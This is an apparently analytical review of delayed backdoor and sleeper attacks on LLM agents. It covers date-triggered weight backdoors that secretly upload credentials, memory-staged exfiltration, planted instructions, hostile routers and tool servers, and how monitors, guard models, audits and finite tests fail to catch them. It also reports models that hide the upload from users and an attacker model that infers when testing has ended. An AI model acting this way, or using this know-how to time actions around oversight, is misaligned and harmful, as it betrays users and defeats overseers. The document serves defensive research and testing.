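In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) put the whole backdoor in the model's weights and made its activation depend on the year. Agents often receive the current date in their system message. The researchers trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3 to work normally when the stated year was before 2026. When it was 2026, the model made the tool call the user needed and added a second one that uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker.

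They then gave each model 1,000 requests with an earlier year and the same requests with the trigger year:

- With the trigger year, the models made the harmful call on 99.6% to 99.9% of requests.
- With an earlier year, they made it on at most 0.6%.
- In 95% to 97% of the attacks, the harmful call appeared alongside the legitimate one.
- None of the replies to the user mentioned the upload.

The training caused the silence. The original model, when shown the same upload and its result, mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies.

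Such a model would have stayed dormant for about three months if installed in October 2025 and for two days if installed on December 30. A tester could end the dormant period by changing the year in the system message, and an agent that received no date would presumably never trigger the attack.

Pallakonda and colleagues note that their method doesn't depend on dates, and that any condition the model can read from its context could serve as the trigger. A request number would work if the agent's software wrote one into the prompt. The software would then do the counting, and the backdoor would only need to recognize the number.

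The researchers tried four ways to detect the backdoor. Safety and factuality benchmarks didn't distinguish the poisoned models from a clean one trained the same way, because these benchmarks measure average behavior on requests without the trigger.

A monitor that inspected each tool call before it ran did much better. A small classifier screened every call and passed the most suspicious to a language model, which read the conversation and judged whether the user's request justified the call. In a test on 10,007 shell commands, the monitor caught every harmful call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. At that rate, an agent that ran 500 legitimate commands a day would trigger about nine false alarms a day. All the harmful calls carried the same payload, however, so the test doesn't show whether the monitor would catch others.

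The third method could expose the backdoor without the trigger. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. At a temperature of 2.0, far above normal use, the poisoned models made the harmful call on 2.1% to 4.1% of requests that had an earlier year. The clean model never made it in 12,000 trials. At a 2% rate, about 150 samples would give a tester a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once. The tester would still have to recognize it as harmful, whereas the researchers already knew what to look for.

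This kind of probing works because training put the payload into the weights, so random sampling can make the model output it. It would reveal nothing about a router that counts to 50, since changing the model's temperature doesn't affect the router's program.

The last method measured how far each model's weights had moved from those of the original Qwen3 model. The poisoned models' weights had moved 2.2 times as far as the clean model's at the smaller size and 1.46 times as far at the larger. The comparison requires training a clean model in the same way as the suspect model, so it suits organizations that host models more than it suits ordinary users.

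### Memory that links one session to the next

Many agents keep notes that their software inserts into the prompt of later sessions. An attack can use these notes to save information from one session for the next, which it can't do in the model's weights. In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) used such notes to carry out attacks in stages, each in a new conversation.

They describe each attack as a Mealy machine, a set of rules in which the current state and the latest observation determine what happens next:

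**(state, observation) → (next state, action)**

The state is a note in the agent's memory, and the observation includes the tools available in the current session. The researchers built separate single-session examples for each rule, then trained one model on all of them. When the agent runs, the note written in one session becomes part of the input to the next, so the separate behaviors combine into a complete attack.

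The main test used five sessions, none of which had both file tools and network tools. A planted string in the first request activated the attack, and the agent saved a note. Without file access, it left the note unchanged. Once it had file access, it copied the target information into memory and updated the state. It then waited for a session with network access to send the information out.

The researchers tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. The models completed every stage correctly in 71.7% to 94.7% of runs. When they left out the initial string, the models took at least one step of the attack in 0% to 7.3% of runs and attempted the final step in less than 1%. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent that keeps its memory in a text file, both models tested completed the attack in 85% of runs.

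The attack has no fixed dormant period and could finish within a few sessions or wait for months, depending on when the user gives the agent the right tools. But another of their designs comes close to a counter. It stores three digits, starting at 000, and sets one of them to 1 each time the agent reads about a particular business problem, such as negative cash flow. At 111, the agent submits a report to a designated address. This worked in 97% to 100% of runs, whatever order the problems appeared in.

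If the note changed with each new session instead of each new problem, it would become a tally of sessions. Dai and colleagues didn't build that version, and a long tally would be fragile because the model has to update it correctly every time. If each update had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, three in a row would be right 97% of the time, but 50 in a row only 61%. At 98% per update, 50 in a row would be right only 36% of the time. A missed update would delay the attack, while a wrong number could trigger it early or prevent it.

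The researchers' own results show that errors build up. In their most demanding design, a seven-session one, the agent had to check whether a saved record was out of date and, if so, collect it again. The share of complete runs ranged from 26% to 91%, depending on the model.

Counting requests instead of sessions would be even harder, because the model would have to write to memory after every request, leaving many similar entries in the agent's logs. A user can open the memory and read even an occasional note. Clearing the memory would also erase the attack's progress, so it would need its initial string again.

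Dai and colleagues tested no defenses. They recommend auditing how stored information affects later actions, and they point out that starting a new conversation doesn't help if the memory persists.

### Marks in the model's own output

A model may be able to carry information between sessions even if the agent has no memory. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a program on Monday and pastes it into a new session on Thursday to add a feature. If a backdoored model left a hidden mark in the code on Monday, it can read that mark on Thursday and add another. Salem and colleagues call this implicit memory. They used it to build "time bombs", backdoors that act only after several hidden conditions have occurred. Each condition adds its own mark, and the payload appears when all the marks are present.

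The three-digit design that Dai and colleagues tested adapts this idea by moving the marks into ordinary agent memory. Its success rate of 97% to 100% therefore doesn't show how reliably marks survive in text that people edit and pass around.

Marks could in principle form a tally, but it would often be wrong. Salem and colleagues explain that this kind of memory can only grow. The model can't determine whether a text is the latest version, so it can't distinguish a mark it deleted from one it hadn't yet added. If the user returned to an earlier copy of the program, every mark added since then would disappear. Requests about other files wouldn't advance the tally, so it would count how many times one piece of text had passed through the model, which may be very different from the number of requests.

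The attack also depends on marked text coming back to a model with the same backdoor. Salem and colleagues argue that this is realistic because AI-written text is common. They cite senior leaders at Microsoft and Google, who said that AI writes or helps write 20% to 30% of new code, and an audit that found AI-generated material in 74.2% of 900,000 new web pages. These figures show that models often have the chance to read AI-written text, but they don't measure how often a particular model gets its own output back.

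A defender could remove some kinds of marks more easily than others. Invisible characters are easy for a model to write, but standard text cleaning strips them out. Marks in word choice or structure are more likely to survive paraphrasing and translation, but models write and read them less reliably. Salem and colleagues therefore expect no single filter to block every version.

### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

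An attacker can also delay an attack without changing the model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) study one such "Sleeper Attack" in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*. The agent reads hostile content in a web page or tool result and keeps it after finishing the task. A later, harmless request then sets off the attack. For example, the planted text might be an instruction to send out private financial details the next time the agent uses email.

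They built 474 scenarios and tested each in four ways, making 1,896 cases. In one version, the attack had to succeed during the task in which the agent read the hostile text. In the others, the text stayed in the conversation, in the agent's memory or in a skill (reusable instructions the agent consults for certain kinds of task). Another language model simulated most of the tools. The table gives average success rates for seven models.

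| What the attacker planted | Same task | Kept in conversation | Kept in memory | Kept in a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to act later | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction that first needs details from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| A false fact, such as a wrong product number | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Delayed attacks succeeded more often than immediate ones in every row. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a planted instruction in 6.2% of cases during the same task, but in 92.6% when the instruction came back as part of a skill. A low success rate for ordinary prompt injection is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist the same attacker later. False facts were especially effective because the agent could do what the user asked, with the right tool, and still act on the wrong account or product.

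In one of their smaller tests, they kept the planted instruction in the conversation and compared cues for setting it off, using 50 cases for each new type of cue. When the cue was a later tool call, the attack succeeded in 12% of cases on both Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.5-Flash. Another cue was a phrase about time in the user's request, such as a mention of a 5 p.m. deadline, rather than the actual time. With that cue, the attack succeeded in 88% of cases on Plus and 82% on Flash.

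The phrase would trigger the attack whether it appeared in the second request or the two-hundredth, so these results don't show that the models were good at keeping time. Emotional wording did almost as well, at 86% and 76%, and mentions of a place or keyword reached 72% and 64%. The results suggest that wording in the user's request is a more reliable cue than an action the agent takes later.

Li and colleagues also measured how long planted content stays effective. They used false facts with Qwen3.5-Plus and inserted harmless tasks before the one that triggered the attack. As the distance grew from one interaction to 20, success fell from 62.7% to 40.7% for facts kept in the conversation, but only from 49.3% to 42.7% for memory and from 68.5% to 63.1% for skills. Each interaction is a whole task, which may involve many requests, so such an attack can outlast a dormant period of 50 requests.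 But the researchers set the delay by choosing when to send the triggering task, and the planted text did no counting.

Planted content can also succeed after an earlier failure. When Qwen3.5-Plus had saved a planted instruction to memory, the attack succeeded in the original session in 41.0% of cases. The researchers retried the failures once in a new session, without planting anything else, and the total success rate rose to 85.6%. A tester who stopped after one failed attempt would have missed many of these cases.

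To check that the results didn't depend on simulated tools, the researchers ran 150 tasks per model in OpenCode, a real coding agent, with working files, databases and web access. The attacks succeeded in 40.0% of tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

Across four models, attacks succeeded 31.8% of the time without protection. Adding cautious instructions to the agent's prompt reduced the rate to 21.4%, and using a guard model to label suspicious tool results reduced it to 19.8%. The best of the three defenses tested also checked what the agent was about to write to memory or a skill and blocked anything that looked unsafe, which reduced the rate to 16.4%. This check can stop an attack before the delay starts, while the hostile text is still available to the monitor, but the success rate was still about half of what it was without protection.

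Two related attacks target long-term memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) examines documents, web pages and code repositories that cause an assistant to save a false memory about its user. The memory can stay dormant and resurface in several later conversations. Trojan Hippo, described by Dai and colleagues, plants an instruction to send out private data when a sensitive topic comes up in a later session. Both attacks depend on the subject of the later conversation, so a user who never raises it might never trigger them.

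### How well each method keeps a schedule

Suppose an attacker wants the first attack to come on request 51, as it did with the router. For each method, the table compares what brings the attack closer and what a user could do to set it back.

| Where the delay sits | What brings the attack closer | What sets it back | How precise the timing is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation length (*MetaBackdoor*) | More text | A new or shortened conversation | Sets in gradually as the text grows |
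| Added module (Ding and colleagues) | Inputs that contain the trigger | Reloading the model | Close to a chosen number of triggered inputs |
| Stated date (Pallakonda and colleagues) | The calendar | Changing the date in the prompt | Exact to the year, whatever the number of requests |
| Agent memory (Dai and colleagues) | Sessions with the right tools or information | Clearing the memory | Stages in order, with no fixed duration |
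| Marks in output (Salem and colleagues) | Reuse of marked text | Cleaning the text or using an older copy | Depends on what people reuse |
| Planted text (Li and colleagues) | A request that matches the cue | Deleting the stored text | Depends on when the cue appears |

Only the added module has a setting that works like D, and it could activate at exactly request 51 only if every request contained the trigger. The module is also a program that stores its own number, so it is more like a hostile router than a backdoor in the weights.

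None of the other methods, as tested, would produce a regular period. The date backdoor fires on nearly every request in the trigger year, which corresponds to k = 1. The staged memory attack ends after one complete run. Planted text can act again whenever a matching request arrives, so any regular pattern would come from the user's habits.

These differences could help an investigator find the source of the delay. If several customers with separate accounts all saw the first altered command on request 51, despite different projects and conversation lengths, the most likely explanation would be a counter in a router or tool server. If the altered commands began for everyone on the same date, or appeared only in long conversations, the model itself would be a more plausible source.

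## Why do checks on single requests miss these attacks?

Checks on single requests can fail against a delayed attack for three separate reasons:

- A check made once, when a user installs a tool or signs up with a router, covers only the dormant period.
- A check on every request does examine the altered replies, but it has no honest original to compare them with, so a well-formed false answer can pass.
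- If the attack acts rarely, a check that flags it will also flag many harmless requests, and someone has to pick out the few real alarms.

The dormant period explains only why one-time checks fail. Without the original answer for comparison, a false answer would be as hard to spot on the first request as on the 51st.

### Checks made once

*When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) divides a tool server into six parts: metadata, configuration, startup code, tools, resources and prompts. A manifest scanner reads the information a server provides about itself, mainly the names, descriptions and input formats of its tools. It might find hidden instructions in a description, like those in the WhatsApp demonstration, if it ran after the description had changed. But a request counter is in the tool's code, not its description.

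Vetting systems such as SafeMCP also screen a server's description before the user approves it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that this misses a server that changes its behavior after adoption. They say static analysis, which examines software without running it, misses such a server too. That is true of a remote server, whose code the customer never receives, but not always of a local one. A local package already contains the instructions for the 51st request when the user installs it, so a careful reviewer might find the counter. By contrast, a review of postmark-mcp's clean versions would have found no theft code.

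Few servers get that kind of review. More than 16,000 were public by August 2025, and Zhao and colleagues report that the main hosting sites had no robust auditing. The researchers built malicious servers for 12 categories of attack and generated many more at almost no cost. They found existing scanners inadequate against these servers, and a delay makes detection even harder.

Approval also tends to last, because most host applications start an approved server at every launch without asking again. Some configurations also download the newest version each time, so even a thorough review in March may not cover the code running in April.

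A router's customers have no code or manifest to scan, so a one-time check means sending some requests and inspecting the replies. All of those requests may fall within the dormant period.

Spot checks during later use can miss the attack too. With D = 50 and k = 20, inspecting every 20th request would cover requests 60, 80 and 100, while the attacks came at 51, 71 and 91. Random sampling avoids this problem. Over 1,000 requests the router would attack 48 times, and a random 5% sample would include two or three of them on average. But if the router attacked only once, the same sample would miss it 95% of the time.

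### Checks on every reply

A schema validator, such as the one in MCP-Guard, checks that each reply has the right structure: the expected fields, with numbers where there should be numbers. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe several false replies that would pass:

- A stock tool returns genuine figures for a different company and relabels them.
- An inventory tool changes "in stock" to "out of stock".
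- A search tool returns an empty list, which the format allows.
- A document tool removes the field that tells the agent which details to keep private.

A check would need the right company's figures to catch the first of these, but the hostile server may be the agent's only source for them.

Tampering by a router poses the same difficulty because, as Xie and colleagues note, the client never receives the original tool call. Sending the request again, directly to the model provider, wouldn't recover that call, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. For example, one untampered response might install a package and another might edit a file.

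A guard model is a second language model that checks whether an action or reply looks acceptable. MindGuard, for example, checks whether each tool result is plausible by itself. A false but plausible result can pass this test, although a guard model can still detect a command that has nothing to do with the user's task.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* measured how often guard models notice such commands. The models saw somewhat more than a single request, since they also received a summary of the task and the agent's recent tool calls. A first stage leaned heavily toward blocking, and a second reconsidered what the first had blocked. The researchers put one malicious tool call at a random point in each of 1,200 runs of Claude Code, and repeated this for four styles of tampering. The table gives the share of malicious calls that each guard model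 blocked.

| Reviewing model | Whole reply replaced | Malicious call added to the real reply | Explanation rewritten to match | Reply regenerated to blend in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% |

Every reviewer did worse when the malicious call arrived alongside the model's genuine work. The two DeepSeek models did worse still when the explanation matched the malicious call. Attack timing was random for every style, so these differences come from how the payload looked, not when it arrived.

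In this test the reviewers reached their own model providers directly. The agents' built-in review features instead send their requests through the same router as everything else, so a hostile operator could change the verdict too. With those features on, the agents blocked none of the malicious calls.

A team that judged its router by whether the agent still fixed bugs could also easily miss the attack. In runs where the router replaced a whole reply, the task success rate fell by less than one percentage point with the two DeepSeek models and by about seven points with Kimi and Qwen.

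### Anomaly screening in the router study

Liu and colleagues tested a different kind of per-request check, which scores each returned tool call for signs of danger. According to Crosley, the score uses features visible to the client, such as risky patterns in shell commands and how random the arguments look. The researchers generated all the samples themselves, so the results may not carry over to real traffic.

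| Type of attack | Flagged, with 6.7% false positives | Flagged, with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Plain injection | 89.0% | 43.5% |
| Swapped software package | 50.0% | Almost none |
| Injection behind a trigger | 50.9% | Not given |

A plain injection might replace an installer's address with the attacker's own, which leaves an odd address in the command. A package swap changes only the package's name, often by a letter or two, and the command still installs from the usual registry. This disguise cut the detection rate from 89% to 50% even when the attack wasn't delayed.

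The 50.9% for injections behind a trigger is harder to interpret. Crosley doesn't say whether those samples include requests on which the trigger was not met, and the answer changes what the number means:

- **Some samples were dormant.** The screen would flag about 6.7% of these by mistake and, if the payloads were plain injections, 89.0% of the rest. A mixture in which about 54% of the samples carried a payload would produce the observed 50.9%. In that case the screen did as well against triggered attacks as against plain ones.
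- **Every sample carried a payload.** The screen then missed about half of the attacks as they happened. Since 50.9% is so close to the result for swapped packages, the payloads may have been mostly of that kind.

The trigger itself would not have made an altered command harder to recognize in either case, because the screen scores one command at a time and a given command gets the same score on request 1 as on request 51. The 50.9% figure is therefore weak evidence that waiting hides a payload from a check that runs on every request.

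An attacker can evade one-time checks and many spot checks through timing alone. If every request is checked, timing helps only if the payload also looks normal enough to pass or to be mistaken for a false alarm.

### Real alarms among false ones

When the attacker acts rarely, honest requests greatly outnumber attacks, so a false-positive rate of 6.7% can produce more false alarms than detected attacks. The numbers below are an illustrative calculation from the screening rates, not a result that Liu and colleagues published.

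Suppose a router with D = 50 and k = 20 handles 1,000 requests. Every reply contains a tool call, and every attack is a plain injection. The router alters 48 replies and leaves 952 alone:

- True alarms: 48 × 0.89 ≈ 43
- False alarms: 952 × 0.067 ≈ 64
- Share of alarms that are real: 43 / (43 + 64) ≈ 40%

The reviewer would also see about three false alarms during the dormant period. After investigating all three and finding nothing, the reviewer might well take the next alarm less seriously.

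The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often the router attacks. The next table shows this for D = 50 and the same screening rates.

| Attacks after the dormant period | Attacks in 1,000 requests | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | 950 | 846 | 3 | 99.6% |
| Every 20th request | 48 | 43 | 64 | 40% |
| Every 100th request | 10 | 9 | 66 | 12% |
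| Once only | 1 | 0.9 | 67 | 1.3% |

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. At the 1% setting, the router with k = 20 would trigger about 21 true alarms and 10 false ones, so two thirds of the alarms would be real, but 27 of the 48 attacks would pass without an alarm. If the attacker swapped packages instead, the looser setting would produce 24 true alarms and 64 false ones, and the stricter setting would catch almost no attacks.

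In the relay study by Wu and colleagues, automatic screens flagged 91 replies (2.7%), and manual review found all of them harmless. Some recommended ordinary packages or used familiar example addresses, and the software that extracts package names had misread others. In the first round, the screens also flagged 16 replies that came straight from the official services. In the second round, the two reviewers initially disagreed about three replies that suggested an optional package for loading a standard dataset. The researchers don't know what share of real injections their screens would have caught, so the manual review gives only limited reassurance.

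Guard models also block harmless calls. In the tests on Claude Code, between 9.0% and 53.2% of the calls they blocked were harmless, depending on the guard model and the style of tampering. The lowest rate came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which blocked 745 malicious calls and 74 harmless ones when the router replaced whole replies. Every run in those tests contained an attack. If only one run in ten had contained one, and the guard model had otherwise behaved the same way, it would have blocked about 75 malicious calls and 74 harmless ones, so about half of its blocks would have been mistakes.

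False alarms hide an attack mainly when a person has to sort through them. If the screening system automatically blocked every call it flagged, it would stop 43 of the 48 attacks in the example but also interrupt 64 harmless commands. About five attacks would still run, and one may be enough to do the damage the attacker wants. An attacker who acts only once has an 11% chance of getting past the screen and sets off at most one real alarm.

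### Rare changes and average results

Averaging can also hide rare tampering. The accuracy comparison by Wu and colleagues at least had a trustworthy reference, the official model's answers. To test the comparison's sensitivity, they simulated relays that answered some requests with a cheaper model. Each comparison used five answers to each of 25 questions.

When GPT-6 Luna supplied 10% of the answers in place of GPT-6 Astra, the test flagged none of 1,000 simulated comparisons. It flagged 4.0% at 25% replacement and 77.7% at 50%. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the substitute, it flagged 47.1% of comparisons at 10% replacement and all of them at 25%. The researchers consider these rates optimistic because they had used the same substitute models to pick the questions.

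An attack with k = 10 also changes a tenth of the replies after the dormant period. The comparison isn't exact, because the simulation replaced answers at random and measured their accuracy, whereas a router might insert a harmful command into an otherwise correct reply. Even so, the choice of substitute mattered as much in the simulation as how often it appeared.

A conspicuous payload makes rare attacks much easier to find. The monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues tested caught every harmful call and had a false positive rate of 1.73%. At those rates, the router with k = 20 would set off 48 true alarms and about 16 false ones, so roughly three quarters would be real. An attacker who varied or disguised the payload would probably be harder to detect.

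## How many test requests would expose one?

If an attack stays dormant for the first D requests, a test can expose it only if at least D + 1 requests reach the same counter. For the router that waited for 50 requests, that means 51. A customer who doesn't know D can't tell how long a test needs to be. Figures below without a named source are illustrative calculations from the firing rule, not measurements. At first, they assume that the tester recognizes every attack.

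### Outlasting the dormant period

If D = 50 and the router counts by account, ten test accounts that send ten requests each reveal nothing, so a tester should send all 51 requests through one account. Sending them in one long session also helps, because it advances any count kept by session, key or account at the same time.

Some published tests are too short to expose an attack that activates late. Each session in Rostamzadeh and colleagues' benchmark ends after 15 tool calls, so the server has to turn hostile before then. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) measures how often a model fails when it receives the same prompt repeatedly. The estimates settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and the paper suggests stopping once they do. That is a reasonable way to save money if the chance of failure stays constant, but a dormant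 attack also produces stable results. A tester who stopped after 50 requests would miss an attack set to fire on the 51st.

A clean test of m requests rules out only dormant periods D shorter than m. After 1,000 clean requests, D could still be 1,000. An attacker could also choose a different D for each customer. If D were equally likely to be any whole number from 20 to 80, a 50-request test would have a 49% chance of exposing the attack, because 30 of the 61 possible values are below 50.

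Very long delays are possible, but they have a drawback for the attacker too. A team that makes 150 model calls a day wouldn't make its 10,001st until day 67, and the attacker would gain nothing from customers who left before then.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves a more general limit. In Singh's model, an evaluator tests a system, issues a certificate that can't be withdrawn, and then stops inspecting. The attacker behaves exactly like an honest system until it sees the certificate. Every possible set of test results is therefore as likely with the attacker as without it, so no analysis of the results can distinguish the two cases. This holds even if the evaluator adapts the test along the way or chooses its contents at random.

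The average number of extra harmful events over the next H uninspected tasks is at least

**H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)**

where v is the chance of a harmful event per task during the attack, p is the chance without it, and an honest system passes the test with probability at least 1 − γ. Suppose an attack harms 5% of tasks, an honest system harms none, and honest systems pass 95% of the time. Over 1,000 tasks, the extra harm comes to at least 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 47.5 events. The length of the test doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer test with the same pass rate leaves the result unchanged.

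An attacker with a fixed D is weaker than this, because a long enough test would catch the attack, but a test shorter than D would still miss it. Singh also ran the experiment with a simulated banking agent. All 48 test runs ended in a certificate, and each then continued for four tasks with the attack on and four with it off. The agent violated a security goal in 96 of the 192 tasks with the attack on, and in none of the 191 usable tasks with it off.

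### Attacks that fire at intervals

On a new account with its own counter, the first attack always comes on request D + 1, so the period k does not affect the length of the test. It does when the test starts later, for example on an account that a team has used for months.

Suppose a router attacks every 20th request and the tester doesn't know where in the cycle the test begins. Ten consecutive requests cover ten of the 20 positions, so they have a 50% chance of including an attack. Twenty consecutive requests are certain to include one.

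A router that attacked at random, with a 1 in 20 chance on each request, would be harder to catch. The chance that m requests all escape attack is 0.95^m, so the chance of catching at least one attack is 1 − 0.95^m.

| Consecutive test requests | Attack on every 20th request | Random attacks, 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 23% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% |
| 20 | 100% | 64% |
| 40 | 100% | 87% |
| 59 | 100% | 95% |

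The certainty in the middle column holds only if the test requests are consecutive on the attacker's counter. If colleagues use the same key during the test, the attack may fall on one of their requests instead. With enough irregular traffic from others, the tester's chances would be closer to those in the last column.

### The rule of three

If an event hasn't happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of the rule, which they can use when a new operation has gone well every time so far. By this rule, 300 test requests without an attack would put the upper limit on the attack rate at about 1%.

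The rule follows from the calculation for random attacks. If each request has a probability p of being attacked, the chance that m requests are all clean is (1 − p)^m. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)^m = 0.05, so m × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3**

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/m.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models. A tester needs 299 clean trials to keep the chance of passing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%, and about 2,995 if the harm rate is 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would pass all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, 59.4% of the time.

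The rule gives a worst-case limit on the risk. For a hospital that has treated 100 patients under a new policy without incident, that limit is 3%. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) as a more realistic estimate, which would be 0.4% here.

Both formulas fail for a router with a dormant period. After 50 clean requests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6% and the other formula gives an estimate of 0.8%. If D = 50 and k = 1, the router attacks every request from the 51st onward, so the true rate is 100%.

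The rule requires independent events with a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a business statistics textbook. With a dormant period, the probability isn't constant, because it is zero for D requests and then jumps to 1/k. The 50 clean requests are therefore good evidence only about the period they came from.

Medical researchers also have to allow for delays. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Following a thousand patients for a day can't reveal a side effect that takes a year to develop. Similarly, many short trials of an agent can't reveal an attack that stays dormant for longer than each trial.

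### Auditing live traffic

An organization can keep checking a share of the requests it makes in ordinary work instead of relying on a test that ends, but checking at a fixed interval can miss every attack. If a router attacks every 20th request and the organization checks every 20th, the gap between the two schedules never changes. The checks catch every attack in one of the 20 possible alignments and miss them all in the other 19, however long the audit lasts.

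Financial auditors face the same problem when they sample records at a fixed interval. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* describes checking every 50th item and warns auditors to make sure the interval doesn't match a pattern in the records.

Changing the interval can help, but more checking isn't always better. The table assumes an attack on every 20th request.

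| Auditor checks | Alignments that ever catch an attack | When they do, a check meets an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10th request | 1 in 10 | Every 20 requests |
| Every 15th request | 1 in 5 | Every 60 requests |
| Every 20th request | 1 in 20 | Every 20 requests |
| Every 21st request | All | Every 420 requests |

If an attack fires on every 20th request, checking every 21st always catches it eventually, because 20 and 21 have no common factor above 1. This also takes slightly less work than checking every 20th. But the auditor doesn't know the attacker's period, and an attacker who learned the auditor's interval could fire at the same interval.

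If the auditor checks requests at random, the attacker can't time attacks to avoid the checks. With D = 50 and k = 20, the router attacks 48 of the first 1,000 requests. If the auditor checks each request with a 5% probability, the chance of catching at least one attack is 1 − 0.95^48, or about 91%. Checking every 20th request would also inspect 2.4 attacks on average across the 20 possible starting points, but it would inspect all 48 from one starting point and none from the other 19.

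Even with a random audit, about 19 attacks succeed on average before the first one is caught, assuming each attack has a 1 in 20 chance of inspection and the audit continues until it catches one. The table shows how this average changes with the share of requests the auditor checks.

| Share checked at random | Chance of catching the first attack | Chance of catching at least one of 48 | Average number that succeed first |
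|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 38% | 99 |
| 5% | 5% | 91% | 19 |
| 10% | 10% | 99% | 9 |
| 20% | 20% | Over 99.9% | 4 |
| 50% | 50% | Over 99.9% | 1 |

A 5% audit is therefore a reasonable way to detect a hostile router but a poor way to prevent harm. If one altered command can take over a developer's machine, the second column matters most, and its values rise only in proportion to the amount of checking.

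A random audit also makes the rule of three usable again, because each request drawn at random from a complete log has the same chance of being an attack, however the attacks were timed. A random sample of 60 from the 1,000 requests above would include at least one of the 48 attacks about 95% of the time. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), issued by the Irish audit regulator IAASA, describes the aim of sampling as drawing conclusions about the population sampled. Here that population is the 1,000 logged requests, so a clean sample does not guarantee that the next request will be clean.

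The standard also notes that when errors share a feature, such as a period of time, an auditor may examine every item with that feature. An investigator could use this approach to find a fixed period. If random checks found altered replies at requests 111, 391 and 451, the gaps would be 280 and 60. The largest number that divides both is 20, so k would have to be 20 or one of its factors, and the investigator could then check the requests at those spacings.

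Singh tested a monitor that kept a running score of an agent's security violations and shut the agent down permanently once there were too many to attribute to chance. Violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current score. Part of that drop occurred because the agent carried out only 12.21 of the 24 tasks on average. Violations per task carried out fell from 0.50 to about 0.31. The monitor used accurate records of which tasks had ended in a violation, which a router's customer may not have.

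### When the tester looks at an attack and misses it

IAASA distinguishes sampling risk from non-sampling risk. Sampling risk is the risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion than checking everything would. Non-sampling risk includes failing to recognize an error in an item the auditor examined. A larger sample reduces only sampling risk.

The second risk can be large. The screen tested by Liu and colleagues flagged 89% of plain injections and 50% of swapped packages. The next table applies those rates to a router that attacks every 20th request. It assumes that the tester investigates every flag and that the screen flags each attack independently of the others.

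| Attacks recognized | Chance of detection in 20 consecutive requests | Consecutive requests needed for at least 95% | Chance of detection with a 5% random audit of 48 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 20 | 91% |
| 89% | 89% | 40 | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 100 | 70% |

The independence assumption probably makes these figures too optimistic. If the router swaps in the same package every time, a screen that misses it once will miss it every time, and 100 requests will be no better than 20. The tester would then need a different kind of check.

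Kaur recommends measuring a test's power with a positive control, a model that the testers know can produce the harmful behavior. Someone testing routers could do the same by building one that alters a reply on request 51, then running the full test against it. If the test misses that attack, a clean result from a commercial router is weak evidence. Catching it would show only that the test can recognize that kind of payload.

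### Cost, realism and attackers who recognize a test

At 15 model calls per coding task, a test of 3,000 requests takes 200 tasks, or 20 working days for a team that completes ten a day. The team could save money by sending short questions to advance the counter. If the router counted every request, the team could send 1,000 short questions, then 20 requests that each produced a tool call. This would expose any attack with an activation delay (D) of up to 1,000 requests and a firing period (k) of up to 20.

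This shortcut would miss an attacker who counts only shell commands, because the count would still be zero after the thousand questions. A router could also recognize the test, since it can read every question and a long series of short ones doesn't look like a developer's work. Ready-made test sets have the same problem. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. Tests made from a team's own past tasks would be harder to recognize, but they cost more to run and may expose private code to the router.

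An attacker can infer from vague hints that a test has probably ended. In another of Singh's experiments, a language model controlled the attack and received a vague hint before each task. The hint read "review" 80% of the time during the test and 20% of the time afterward. The model's estimate of the probability that the test was over averaged 7% during the test and 74% afterward. When the hints were chosen by coin flip, the averages were 14% and 49%.

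The useful hints were also associated with more harm, with 2.07 violations over the eight tasks after the test, compared with 1.41 for the coin flips. This result is less certain because some outcomes were missing. When Singh filled in the missing outcomes with the least favorable values, the difference shrank from 0.67 to 0.28, and its confidence interval included zero.

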